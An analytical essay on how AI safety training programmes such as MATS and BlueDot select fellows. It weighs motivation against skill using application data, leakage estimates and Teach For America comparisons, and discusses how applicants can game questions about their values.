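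The workshop participant who decided to work on AI safety and within months was doing capabilities work at OpenAI is a reason for caution, as are the founders of AI companies who began with worries about AI. Concern about AI may help people turn down money, but it does much less to stop them from deciding that building advanced AI is the responsible thing to do. It could even make them more open to that idea, because an argument about preventing catastrophe won't persuade someone who doesn't care about catastrophe. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about pay and status than about where motivated people end up.

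There is a little evidence about pay. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited how 17 programmes measure their own results. She highlighted a survey of MATS alumni in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and the most enthusiastic were probably the most likely to reply. Giving up a stipend for a few months is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a large salary for years. Still, the result suggests that money was not the main attraction for a substantial minority.

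Thomas-Walters interpreted the same figure less favourably, arguing that people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have entered alignment research without it. A programme that selects them may therefore report the results of its selection as effects of its training.

Selecting the most committed applicants steers a programme's effects very little if steering means changing where people end up, since they were already heading for safety work, but selection is crucial if steering means deciding whose progress to speed up. Kidd has clearly said that MATS aims to speed people up. He told Haimes that MATS picks the best people rather than those on whom it could have the largest effect, because it wants to get them quickly into roles where they can lead research and supervise others. Under this approach, selecting for motivation keeps the programme's help away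 from people who would use it for something else, but it doesn't persuade anyone to work on safety.

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison between its participants and similar people it turned away, although all of them score applicants and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposed checking what applicants just above and just below the cut-off went on to do, which would not require programmes to change how they select. Counting how many in each group went into capabilities work would show whether a programme had moved marginal applicants towards or away from that work. Comparing applicants with high and low scores for motivation would test the fourth premise more directly.

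### Is the field short of conviction or of people to do the work?

The participant who began the November discussion had suggested that someone with a deep understanding of AI safety but no technical skill is worth more to the field than a skilled person with no understanding. Another commenter thought this was out of date, arguing that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field is short of people to carry them out. The commenter added that alignment research has become harder, because researchers have to work with complicated training methods and infrastructure to keep up with advances in AI. Without any technical skill, a person's opinions would not be grounded in how the systems behave, on this view.

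Others disputed nearly every step. Senior researchers have had more ideas than time for years, so that surplus can't explain why programmes should care less about understanding now than they used to. Only some good alignment research needs heavy engineering. One commenter doubted that the ideas were good, since the field still lacks ideas that are likely to solve alignment. And if mentors propose similar projects because they share the same mistaken beliefs, a cohort of excellent engineers who can't judge the projects will carry out the mistake faster.

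Kidd bases his case for research skill on a distinction between three kinds of researcher and organiser. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, "connectors" start new lines of research, and "amplifiers" manage and support other people. MATS mainly trains iterators, because most mentors want them. Kidd thought Habryka was looking for different skills than most of the mentors whom MATS's experts rate highly were. He said that most of the technical mentors Habryka himself admires care mainly about research ability and think people can learn strategy and judgment on the job. In Kidd's experience, fellows didn't want much formal teaching on strategy either. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and they drew less interest than its seminars.

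Habryka agreed that people can often pick up strategic judgment and research taste at work, but he felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk. If people can learn strategy later, an applicant's ignorance of the standard arguments is a weak reason to reject them, and the remaining disagreement is about whether to require concern about existential risk.

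Kidd expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI systems take over the iterators' work, and the participant who began the November discussion thought AI systems could already do much of the implementation. As AI does more of this work, the execution argument weakens, and a programme would have more reason to look for people who can decide what is worth doing, which takes good judgment as well as good intentions.

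### Using people who are indifferent to the risk

The commenter who stressed execution also argued that safety researchers can form useful coalitions with people who don't much care about existential risk. For example, a safety organisation can contract out toolmaking to good engineers who don't care about the risk. The commenter who made the steering argument doubted that such people would stay in toolmaking when capabilities work offers them more.

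An organisation that hires a contractor to build a tool keeps the tool whatever the contractor does next. A training programme gives its trainees teaching, contacts and a credential up front, and most of what it hopes to get in return comes later, from people who have no obligation to it. Indifference therefore matters much more in a trainee than in a contractor. A safety organisation that wants the engineer's tools can buy them without using one of the few places on a fellowship.

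### Who should choose the fellows

Another objection is that the programme shouldn't make this decision. The same commenter observed that MATS influences its intake mainly by choosing mentors, who then set their own requirements. The commenter wanted to defer almost completely to mentors about whom they supervise. On this view, anyone unhappy with the selection of fellows should question the choice of mentors.

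Kidd gave practical reasons for this arrangement in a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit. He called mentors MATS's "main client". They are volunteers, the best of them want to work only with the best people, and strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS can't make mentors take people they don't want, and would lose mentors if it tried. In the interview with Haimes, he described the process as a chain of trust in which expert advisers choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows, so at each stage MATS defers to the people best placed to judge.

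The chain's weakness is that mentors judge applicants mainly for the current project. One commenter wanted to leave the choice to mentors, and another raised this problem in reply. A later comment, apparently by the first commenter, accepted much of this and suggested that MATS could balance the mentors' choices by also looking for people who will reduce risk in the long term.

MATS could screen for motivation and still respect mentors' choices, because mentors rank only the applicants whom MATS has already let through, about 600 in summer 2026. If MATS gave weight to motivation at that earlier stage, mentors would be choosing from a different group, which some might dislike, but they would choose as freely as they do now and would not have to accept a fellow they didn't want.

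### What MATS's estimate implies about leakage

In 2023 MATS defended selecting for motivation more firmly than its 2026 scoring formula would suggest. It said that its outreach and selection were meant to attract people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risk, and that its application required "earnest engagement with complex AI safety questions". A commenter called such measures counterproductive, arguing that everyone already knew AI was the best field for money or status. MATS agreed that it was very unlikely to add to the excitement about AI, but still wanted to select for motivation because access to scientists at leading companies could attract ambitious people with no interest in existential risk. In its view, accepting them might speed up their contribution to capabilities and take places from people who did want to reduce the risk.

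In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS also roughly estimated that one more median MATS participant working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research has more easy gains left. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and argued that if it did, the good done by the other participants would far outweigh the harm.

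The estimate makes it possible to work out how much leakage into capabilities work a programme could tolerate. Suppose that each fellow who goes into safety does 1 unit of good, that each fellow who goes into capabilities work does h units of harm, and that a fraction f of the fellows go into capabilities work. For a cohort of N fellows,

net benefit = N × [(1 − f) − f × h]

This is zero when

f = 1 / (1 + h)

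If one safety researcher offsets the harm done by five capabilities researchers, h is 1/5 and the net benefit disappears only when 83% of fellows go into capabilities work. If one offsets ten, the figure is 91%. The table also includes cases in which a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, or far more.

| Harm per capabilities researcher, relative to the good one safety researcher does | Leakage that cancels the benefit | Out of 120 fellows |
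|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | 109 |
| One fifth | 83% | 100 |
| Equal | 50% | 60 |
| 10 times | 9% | 11 |
| 49 times | 2% | 2 or 3 |

If Kidd's 2% is about right, each capabilities researcher would have to do more than 49 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good for MATS to do more harm than good. Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic might believe the ratio is close to that, but few others would.

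The calculation favours the programme in several ways. It counts everyone who doesn't go into capabilities work as useful, which critics of current safety research would reject. If half the cohort did work that made no difference either way, the break-even points would fall by half, to about 42–45% on MATS's estimate and 25% if harm equals benefit. MATS compared median researchers, but a fellow good enough to be hired by a frontier company would probably do more for capabilities than the median researcher, and most such fellows would not be working on image generation. An average also obscures the fact that a few people, such as an alumnus who founds a major AI company, can matter far more than the rest.

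A cohort can also be worth running and still do less good than it could have. If a programme replaces one fellow who would have gone into capabilities work with one who goes into safety, it gains 1 unit of good and avoids h units of harm. MATS's figures put h at 0.1 to 0.2, so the total is 1.1 to 1.2 units. Of MATS's two reasons for selecting motivated people, the loss of a place that could have gone to a future safety researcher therefore counts for five to ten times as much as the boost to capabilities, although discussions of selection tend to dwell on the danger of training the wrong people. The same loss occurs when a fellow leaves AI altogether or spends a career on safety work of no value.

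### How much skill a motivation screen would cost

A programme that turned away skilled people because they seemed uncommitted would have to fill their places with less skilled people. According to the comment that MATS should look for long-term motivation, MATS could select for it without giving up much technical skill, because it receives 100 times as many applications as it can accept. The ratio in summer 2026 was about 18 to 1, but the conclusion still holds up reasonably well.

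Suppose that 2,200 people apply for 120 places, and that their skill and motivation both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Measure each in standard deviations from the average applicant. The average skill of the best fraction p of a group is

average skill = φ(z) / p

where z is the score that only a fraction p of the group exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that score. If the programme chooses on skill alone, p is 120/2,200, or 5.5%, so z is 1.60 and the average fellow is 2.03 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the programme first discards the less motivated half, it chooses 120 from 1,100. Then p is 10.9%, z is 1.23, and the average skill is 1.71.

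The average fellow's skill would be about 0.3 standard deviations lower, ahead of roughly 96% of applicants instead of 98%. The loss grows quickly as the screen gets stricter, as the table shows for a programme that could measure motivation perfectly.

| Applicants kept after the motivation screen | Average skill of the 120 fellows | Average motivation of the 120 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,200 | 2.03 | 0.00 |
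| Most motivated 90% (1,980) | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| Most motivated half (1,100) | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| Most motivated quarter (550) | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Most motivated tenth (220) | 0.73 | 1.75 |

Rejecting only the least motivated tenth of applicants loses almost none of the advantage of having so many to choose from, so a programme that is confident it can spot the clearly uninterested has little reason to admit them. Accepting only the most motivated tenth would lose most of that advantage.

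Real applicants won't fit the model exactly. If motivated people also tend to be more skilled, perhaps because they have spent years preparing, screening for motivation loses less skill. If they tend to be less skilled, it loses more, and Kidd thinks this happens with founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he argued that the sceptical, risk-averse mindset that makes people most alert to catastrophe is not the one that leads them to raise money and start companies. A strict screen for concern could then remove many of the people he most wants.

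Averages may also be the wrong measure. Someone who has rated hundreds of candidates for the training programme ML4Good, commenting on Thomas-Walters's audit, said that a course for 15 people is run mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. In the model, discarding half the applicants gives even the most skilled a 50% chance of being rejected. A programme that depends on a few exceptional people might prefer to score motivation as one criterion among several, so that great skill can make up for doubts about motivation.

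However, programmes don't measure skill perfectly either. Thomas-Walters cites a comparison of a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a programme's skill score has a correlation of only 0.5 with real ability, the loss of 0.3 standard deviations in the score means a loss of about 0.16 standard deviations in ability.

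The same is true of motivation, where an imperfect measure does more damage. The table's last column assumes that the programme can measure motivation directly. If the screen's correlation with real motivation were 0.3, discarding the lower half would raise the fellows' average motivation by 0.24 standard deviations instead of 0.80. If the correlation were zero, there would be no gain, and the programme would still have given up the skill.

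## What application data show about measuring motivation

A programme that screens for motivation gives up some skill among the people it admits, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well it can measure motivation. MATS has compared its applicants' scores with mentors' choices and ratings, and BlueDot has compared its applicants' scores with their performance on one of its courses. Neither comparison ran long enough to show who stayed in safety work. Outside AI, Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach for two years in low-income communities, scored applicants on commitment to its mission, and an economist later compared those scores with pupils' test results.

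### How much a score has to predict

Validity is how well a measure predicts the thing it is meant to predict. Psychologists usually express it as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the score has no relation to the trait and 1 if it tracks the trait perfectly. When a programme takes the highest scorers, the average gain in the trait is

gain = r × i

Here i is the selection intensity, the average score of the people chosen, measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. The gain is the improvement over choosing at random, also in standard deviations. Naylor and Shine proposed this approach in 1965, and *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, sets out the calculation.

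For 120 places and 2,200 applicants, i is 2.03. A motivation score with an r of 0.1 would therefore raise the fellows' average motivation by 0.20 standard deviations, making the average fellow more motivated than 58% of applicants. With an r of 0.3, the gain would be 0.61 standard deviations, and the average fellow would be more motivated than 73% of applicants.

A programme would have to ignore skill completely to get those gains. If it used the score only to turn away the lowest scorers, it would gain much less.

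| How the programme uses the score | Selection intensity | Gain if r = 0.1 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the lowest fifth | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rejects the lowest half | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Takes only the top 120 of 2,200 | 2.03 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Even these figures are generous, because they assume the alternative is random selection, and no programme selects at random. If the existing procedure already favours motivated people, only the improvement in validity counts. For example, if mentors' choices correlate at 0.1 with motivation, perhaps because motivated people have more relevant experience, replacing those choices with a score that correlates at 0.3 would raise the average motivation of those selected by (0.3 − 0.1) × 2.03, or 0.41 standard deviations.

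Research on hiring suggests that values between 0.1 and 0.3 are realistic. In *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, Arthur, Bell and colleagues combined earlier results on how well a person's fit with an organisation predicts what they do there. Fit is close to what AI safety programmes call value alignment. They estimated its validity at 0.15 for job performance, from 36 sets of results, and at 0.24 for turnover (whether people leave), from only eight. Turnover is closer to commitment than job performance is. But fit might predict less about where people go after a bootcamp, because they have no post to stay in, whereas an employee who stays keeps a job and a salary.

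To calculate r for a motivation score, a programme would need a trustworthy measure of applicants' motivation later on. No AI safety programme discussed here has one, so each has used a substitute.

### A score for agreeing about AI risks

On its summer 2026 application form, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks. It scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS calls this a theory-of-change alignment score, although it doesn't depend on what applicants write about their own plans. MATS also asked applicants which kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, they had taken part in and for how long.

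MATS's unsigned May 2026 analysis, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, tests whether signals of applicants' engagement with AI safety predicted which of them the streams wanted. MATS wanted the results to help design its next cohort. It also treated the analysis as partial evidence for or against Chris Ackerman's argument, made in a memo, that MATS should filter more aggressively for mission alignment.

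An applicant counted as a success if at least one stream put them on its ranked list. MATS preferred this to counting offers because cohort size limits the number of offers. About 188 (8.5%) of the 2,199 applicants with a score were successes.

MATS reported the results as AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives each AUC with its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

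| What MATS measured | All applicants | Late-stage applicants on the empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference ordering | 0.646 (0.607–0.688) | 0.612 (0.562–0.661) |
| Length of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 (0.549–0.646) | 0.573 (0.510–0.632) |
| Number of kinds of activity | 0.525 (0.501–0.547) | 0.518 (0.494–0.542) |

If one ranked and one unranked applicant are picked at random, the ranked applicant has the higher score for ordering risks about 65% of the time (an AUC of about 0.65). The skills composite had an AUC of 0.82 on the whole empirical pool, but that comparison makes the composite look better than it is, because the composite largely determined who got far enough for a stream to rank them.

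MATS also gives a correlation of 0.139 between the risk-ranking score and being ranked. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are low when few people succeed, and only 8.5% of applicants were ranked. If mentors' opinions of applicants followed a bell curve, with the ranked applicants at the top, the score's correlation with those opinions would be about 0.25. That is respectable for a question that takes a few minutes, but the score's correlation with motivation itself could be higher, lower or zero.

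The number of activities applicants reported was almost useless as a measure of motivation. MATS suggests that the count barely distinguishes people with one substantial activity from people with three superficial ones, and recommends instead asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. A fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes for many applicants, which made the detailed answers unreliable but did not affect the count.

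MATS's summary puts both measures near 0.5, the score for guessing, but length of involvement scored 0.597, which is closer to the risk-ranking score than to 0.5. That figure covers only 1,235 applicants, because the analysis discarded answers that software couldn't convert into a number, including any longer than 80 characters. Some of the discarded answers may have come from people with the most to describe. Years of involvement are also ambiguous, since they can include years of only reading a newsletter.

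The risk-ranking score may add little to MATS's assessment of applicants' skills. Among the 791 late-stage applicants on the empirical track, the skills composite had an AUC of 0.678. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the risk-ranking score raised this to 0.705. The confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so there may have been no improvement. Adding the number of activities lowered the AUC by 0.002.

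### What a cut-off would have done

The simplest way to use such a score is to reject everyone below a cutoff. MATS divided applicants into fifths by score, and the share of applicants whom streams ranked rose from each fifth to the next. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Fifth of applicants by score | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream | Number ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
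| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

If MATS had rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, it would have had 449 fewer applications to read and lost 17 (9%) of the 188 people whom streams later ranked. Rejecting 449 applicants at random would have lost about 38 of them. The score is therefore useful for a programme that has too many applications to read.

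A stricter cut-off looks much worse. Rejecting the lowest two fifths would have lost 40 ranked applicants, and accepting only the highest fifth would have lost 124, about two thirds of all ranked applicants. Streams also passed over 85% of the people in the highest fifth, so that group was far from a list of good candidates.

MATS concluded that most of the score's effect came before the last stage, because people with low scores seldom got that far. The figures only partly support this, because the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.646 among all applicants to 0.612 among late-stage empirical applicants, and the confidence intervals overlap. Among applicants MATS had already judged capable, streams still tended to prefer those who agreed with the reference ordering.

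### What mentors' choices leave out

Motivation might explain the streams' preference, but so might other things. Applicants who have read a lot about AI safety will know which risks the field worries about most, and will probably have done more relevant research. Applicants who share MATS's outlook will order the risks as MATS does, and may also appeal to mentors with similar views. An applicant who worries about AI constantly but thinks MATS has the order wrong gets a low score. Of the five things that programmes conflate, the score comes closest to measuring understanding and shared outlook, and it can't show whether an applicant cares if a catastrophe happens.

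Applicants ranked the risks on the first-stage form, which a language model screened. If that model, or a person checking its work, considered the ranking, low scorers would have been less likely to reach a stream, and part of the link between the score and the streams' choices would come from MATS's own screening.

A deeper problem with judging a motivation screen by whether it agrees with mentors is that the screen is meant to correct mentors' focus on the current project, so it would have to reject some people they want. The analysis counts all 17 ranked applicants in the lowest fifth as mistakes by the screen. They could be thoughtful dissenters whom MATS would have been wrong to reject, or skilled people with no interest in the risks, whom the screen was meant to catch. Following up these applicants and the ranked applicants in the highest fifth would take little effort and could show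 more, although 17 is a small sample.

Mentors' choices may not even be a good guide to how well fellows do on the project itself. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that applicants' scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted admission to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with the ratings mentors later gave fellows. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* concludes that the test picks out something evaluators value in applicants that doesn't carry over into research engineering during the fellowship. A motivation score could likewise predict admission without predicting how fellows perform.

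Range restriction is another possible explanation for the coding result. Most people who got in had high coding scores, so there was little difference left among them that could predict anything. One commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, an analysis of admissions to a student course, pointed out that height has little to do with pay among players in the top American basketball league, but teams aren't wrong to choose tall players. The coding test might likewise separate competent programmers from hopeless ones in the full pool of applicants. Range restriction may also affect motivation scores, if the least interested applicants are already gone by the time anyone rates the fellows.

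### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

MATS mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8% of the variance between fellows in the average of these ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth.

The data included the coding test, level of education and counts of the skills applicants had shown at different levels of experience. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, they also included four scores from human reviewers, including one for "AI safety motivation". The summary gives the share explained as below 25% in every cohort, but it was above 25% in two of the three.

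The measures probably predict less than the figures suggest. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and the more measures an analysis includes, the more variance it explains by luck. If MATS entered three separate skill counts, it had five measures for the seventh cohort. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 people, so the 8% for that cohort is no evidence of prediction. The standard correction for the number of measures lowers the eighth cohort's figure to about 23% and the ninth's to about 12%.

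The motivation score's contribution is hard to isolate. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that reviewers' four scores, for motivation, research independence, publication record and technical execution, together explained 16% of the variance in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth. MATS named publication record and research independence as promising signals, but not motivation. References from AI safety organisations added nothing to the four scores, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*.

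The mission alignment rating looks like a more direct test of motivation, but mentors don't seem to judge it separately from the other three ratings. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that in the four cohorts studied, a single underlying score accounted for 60% to 69% of the variance in ratings, and mission alignment contributed almost as much to this score as domain skill did. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow rates them highly on everything. Another possible explanation is that fellows who care more do better work. Mentors see a fellow's code every week but seldom see them turn down a job, so the rating probably contains little information about commitment. The part of the rating that the overall score doesn't explain might contain some, but MATS warns that the samples of around 100 fellows are too small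 to interpret it.

Kidd argued that cohorts were improving, partly because their ratings had risen. MATS found that the average rating barely changed from the sixth cohort to the ninth, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, though Kidd may have been comparing with earlier cohorts. The partly centralised review used for the ninth cohort brought no visible improvement either. MATS advises against expecting a new selection process to raise quality much, since the applicant pool probably matters more. Mentors may also raise their standard for a 7 as fellows improve, in which case steady ratings would hide real improvement.

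In May 2026 MATS could compare the risk-ranking score with mentors' choices but not with fellows' work, because its summer cohort had only just begun and had no ratings yet.

### BlueDot's "strong yes" applicants

BlueDot tested its admissions earlier and on a less selective course. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) looks back at one round of BlueDot's online AI alignment course. Reviewers scored each application on several measures, mostly from three open questions, then gave it an overall grade from "strong no" to "strong yes". The course usually accepted people with the top two grades and some graded "neutral".

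Jones compared the "strong yes" participants with the rest on three outcomes.

| Outcome | "Strong yes" participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the facilitator as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' highlights was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with three comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is about one in seven. Facilitators varied a good deal in whom they highlighted, and they may have responded to the same enthusiasm that had impressed the reviewers.

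Jones thought two tendencies were cancelling out. "Strong yes" applicants were often keener to learn and to work in AI safety, and had a clearer idea of how they could have an impact, but they were also busier. Some held senior jobs and felt no need to do a project because their work already amounted to one. If this is right, attendance and projects partly measure free time, and a programme that judged motivation by them would underrate some of its most committed people.

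The retrospective describes one direct attempt to select for commitment. BlueDot had found teenagers unreliable on earlier courses, so it set a very high bar for the few it admitted in March 2024 and tried to choose committed ones. They still had the worst attendance of any group, averaging 4.5 sessions compared with 7.6 for working professionals, though a couple submitted reasonable projects. Career stage also predicted project quality better than reviewers' grades did. Among PhD students, 27% produced a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors.

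BlueDot also seems to have turned away suitable people. When Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, some were working in AI safety or seriously trying to. Among participants whom BlueDot classed as strong, 20% had received a "neutral" grade, compared with 25% of everyone on the course. Jones took this as a sign that the grades had some predictive power, but the comparison is partly circular, because BlueDot counted anyone with a "strong yes" grade as a strong participant. Jones thought the main problem with these applications was a vague path to impact, and BlueDot changed its form. A clearer question might bring out plans that some of these people already had, but it would also help applicants who had no plan until the form asked for one.

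An effective altruism group at Yale had a similar experience with its introductory fellowship, which it had long recommended running selectively. Its organisers noticed that some people who had barely got in became extremely engaged, so they compared interview scores with later engagement, a closer measure of commitment than a project or a mentor's rating. Across four cohorts, *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports two slightly negative correlations and two slightly positive ones, none above 0.10. The groups were tiny, however, and the confidence interval for autumn 2019 runs from −0.37 to 0.69, so the interviews could have predicted engagement well or favoured less engaged applicants. The organisers decided that interviews took too much time to justify without evidence that they worked.

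### Teach For America's admission scores

Teach For America (TFA) selection scores can be compared with an outcome that doesn't depend on the selectors' opinions. In 2010 more than 46,000 people applied for just over 4,000 places. TFA scored applicants on eight criteria, using essays, a group activity, recommendations and a sample lesson. The economist Will Dobbie matched the scores of about 380 New York teachers with their pupils' test results.

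In *Teacher Characteristics and Student Achievement*, Dobbie (2011) found that Teach For America (TFA) teachers' scores for past achievement, leadership and perseverance went with larger pupil gains in mathematics. Their scores for leadership and commitment to TFA's mission went with larger gains in English. The effects were small. In *TFA Selection Criteria Linked to Student Gains*, Sawchuk (2011) reported that pupils scored 0.054 standard deviations higher in mathematics for each standard deviation in their teacher's leadership score. That is about a third of the 0.15 advantage that TFA teachers had over other teachers in an earlier study that assigned pupils at random.

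This is some of the best evidence that a mission score can predict anything, but it is thin. Sawchuk notes that the English results were less precise than those for mathematics. With eight criteria and two subjects, one or two links could easily appear by chance. NCTQ's *Choosing talented teachers*, a summary by an American group that studies teacher quality, adds that the scores didn't predict performance in the second year, probably because new teachers learn quickly. People running an AI safety programme hope for an effect that lasts much longer than a year.

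TFA's measure was also narrower than its name suggests. Sawchuk says it assessed whether candidates believed TFA's goals were attainable. Someone can believe this and still leave teaching for a law firm. Even so, the belief might help in the classroom, since a teacher who thinks poor children can catch up has a reason to keep trying. The closest question for an AI safety programme would be whether applicants think technical or policy work can reduce the risk. Most of the screening questions programmes ask are about how serious the danger is, but an applicant can consider the danger very serious while believing that nothing will help.

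TFA always combined commitment with other scores, according to *The Impact of Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2011). Between 2003 and 2006, an applicant could get in through any of six combinations of scores. For example, TFA admitted everyone with the highest possible achievement score as long as their other scores, including commitment, were minimally acceptable. From 2007 it ranked applicants by a weighted sum of all the scores, after a review that made the scores better predictors of its own measures of classroom success. AI safety programmes could copy either method, but they have no equivalent of classroom success to adjust the weights against.

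The weighted sum also let Dobbie and Fryer compare the later careers of applicants just above and just below the cut-off, the same comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed for AI safety programmes. The published version, *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015), concludes that taking part made people more likely to work in education. Only about 30% of the main cohort answered the survey, despite reminders, phone calls and a $5,000 prize draw. The comparison measures the programme's effect on people with similar scores, so it can't show whether high scorers on commitment stayed in education longer than low scorers. A survey of all applicants could address both questions, if enough of the rejected ones replied.

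## Why candidates can game questions about their values

The MATS and BlueDot figures come from rounds in which most applicants probably didn't know how reviewers would score their answers. Once a programme openly relies on a question about values, applicants have a reason to prepare for it, and their answers may become less informative.

In November 2025, Lermen, in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, proposed testing whether MATS applicants understand the basic case for worrying about AI. Simon Lermen had attended MATS's fourth and eighth cohorts, and his post began the discussion in which a commenter called selection the best steering tool. Applicants would answer four questions without internet access or help from a language model:

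1. Why might a system trained by reinforcement learning start to seek power?
2. Why might training leave an AI with strange preferences that nobody predicted?
3. Why would something smarter than people be very dangerous, or why wouldn't it?
4. Why should people expect only one critical attempt at alignment, or why shouldn't they?

He also suggested that applicants could choose one of a few leading thinkers in AI safety and explain that person's basic views, again without help. He would be very impressed by anyone who could explain the main points of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book many of his fellow participants had pre-ordered.

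A commenter, apparently the one who wanted MATS to leave selection to mentors, replied that Lermen's questions were probably easy to game and that there were "much better tests of value alignment", but didn't name any.

### What the four questions would still achieve

Someone who can't answer any of the four questions probably hasn't read even an introduction to AI safety. Lermen met people in the eighth cohort who seemed never to have thought about existential risk from AI. He thinks AI is now so prominent that most people have had a chance to consider where it might lead, and he is pessimistic about anyone who hasn't yet concluded that it is dangerous. On this reasoning, failing the test would reveal much more about an applicant than passing it.

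The test would also be an easy way to settle the dispute between Habryka and Kidd over how many MATS participants can explain existential risk. MATS could ask a cohort the four questions in its first and last weeks. The results might be more reliable than results at admission, because fellows who already have their places have little reason to cram.

Cramming has some value, because applicants have to learn the arguments and some will find them convincing. But preparing takes little effort compared with what an applicant stands to gain. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200 and makes about one offer for every eighteen applicants, so a typical applicant's chance of a place is worth about $1,070 in stipend alone. The stipend pays for twelve weeks of work, so not all of this is profit, but ten hours of reading would still be worthwhile for somebody who only wanted MATS on their CV.

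The questions also favour some honest answers over others. The last two leave room for an applicant to argue that the danger is overstated, but the first two assume that AI could go wrong in a particular way. A marker who wanted to test understanding would have to give full credit to a well-argued rejection of that premise.

### How applicants learn the wanted answer

Questions about values are easier to prepare for than tests of skill because candidates mostly need to know what answer the assessor wants. Candidates taking a coding test know that the assessor wants a working program, but they still have to be able to write one. Applicants to an AI safety programme can guess that assessors want people who worry about AI, and they can claim to worry about it whether or not they do.

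Programmes also publish what a strong answer contains. *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) reports how a language model sorted the rejected applications from BlueDot's June 2024 round. The most common problem, in 54% of them, was a vague account of how the course would lead to useful work. Another 35% misunderstood the course's focus, for example by treating it as preparation for a general job in AI. BlueDot says strong applicants specify the concrete steps they'll take after the course, how the course will help with those steps, and how the steps could contribute to AI safety.

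The post includes invented examples of strong applications. In one, a product manager at a health company has seen a job at the government's AI Safety Institute, spoken to a recruiter and learnt that they should first study AI safety. In another, an applicant finishing a master's degree can't decide between AI safety and global poverty. The second example shows honest applicants that they may admit to being unsure, but it also shows others how to feign uncertainty credibly. BlueDot also classes research on bias in credit models as a moderate fit and research on catastrophic risks as a good fit, so an applicant who works on bias can see how to reword their application.

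MATS advises applicants to become familiar with AI risk models and to focus on building clear signals of research ability, "mission alignment" and engagement with the community. It is hard to build signals of research ability without becoming a better researcher, but an applicant can signal mission alignment, for example by attending events and using the right vocabulary, without coming to care more about the mission.

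Applicants can also learn from being rejected. BlueDot published its analysis of the June applications while it was taking applications for October, so anyone it had just turned away could read what had probably gone wrong and try again. Applicants can compare notes with people who got in, too. Asking the same questions every round makes this easier, but if a programme changes them every round, it can't compare answers across cohorts, which it would need to do to find out whether the questions work.

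Some applicants also convince themselves that they hold the values they describe. *The impact of correlations for faking on the validity of noncognitive measures* (Schmitt and Oswald, 2006) separates impression management, which is deliberate, from self-deception, the normal tendency to see oneself favourably without meaning to mislead anyone. Someone who spends a weekend writing 400 words on why they want to prevent an AI catastrophe may come to believe it. An interviewer looking for signs of lying won't find any, since the applicant isn't lying. The belief may be the start of a real commitment, or it may not last beyond the application.

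This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Lermen wanted MATS to have something like the score candidates get from other users' votes on LessWrong, "but harder to Goodhart". MATS's risk-ranking score is particularly vulnerable. It predicted streams' choices when applicants had little reason to guess the reference ordering. If MATS used the score to reject people and the ordering leaked, any applicant who saw it could copy it in a minute, and the score would then only show who had seen it.

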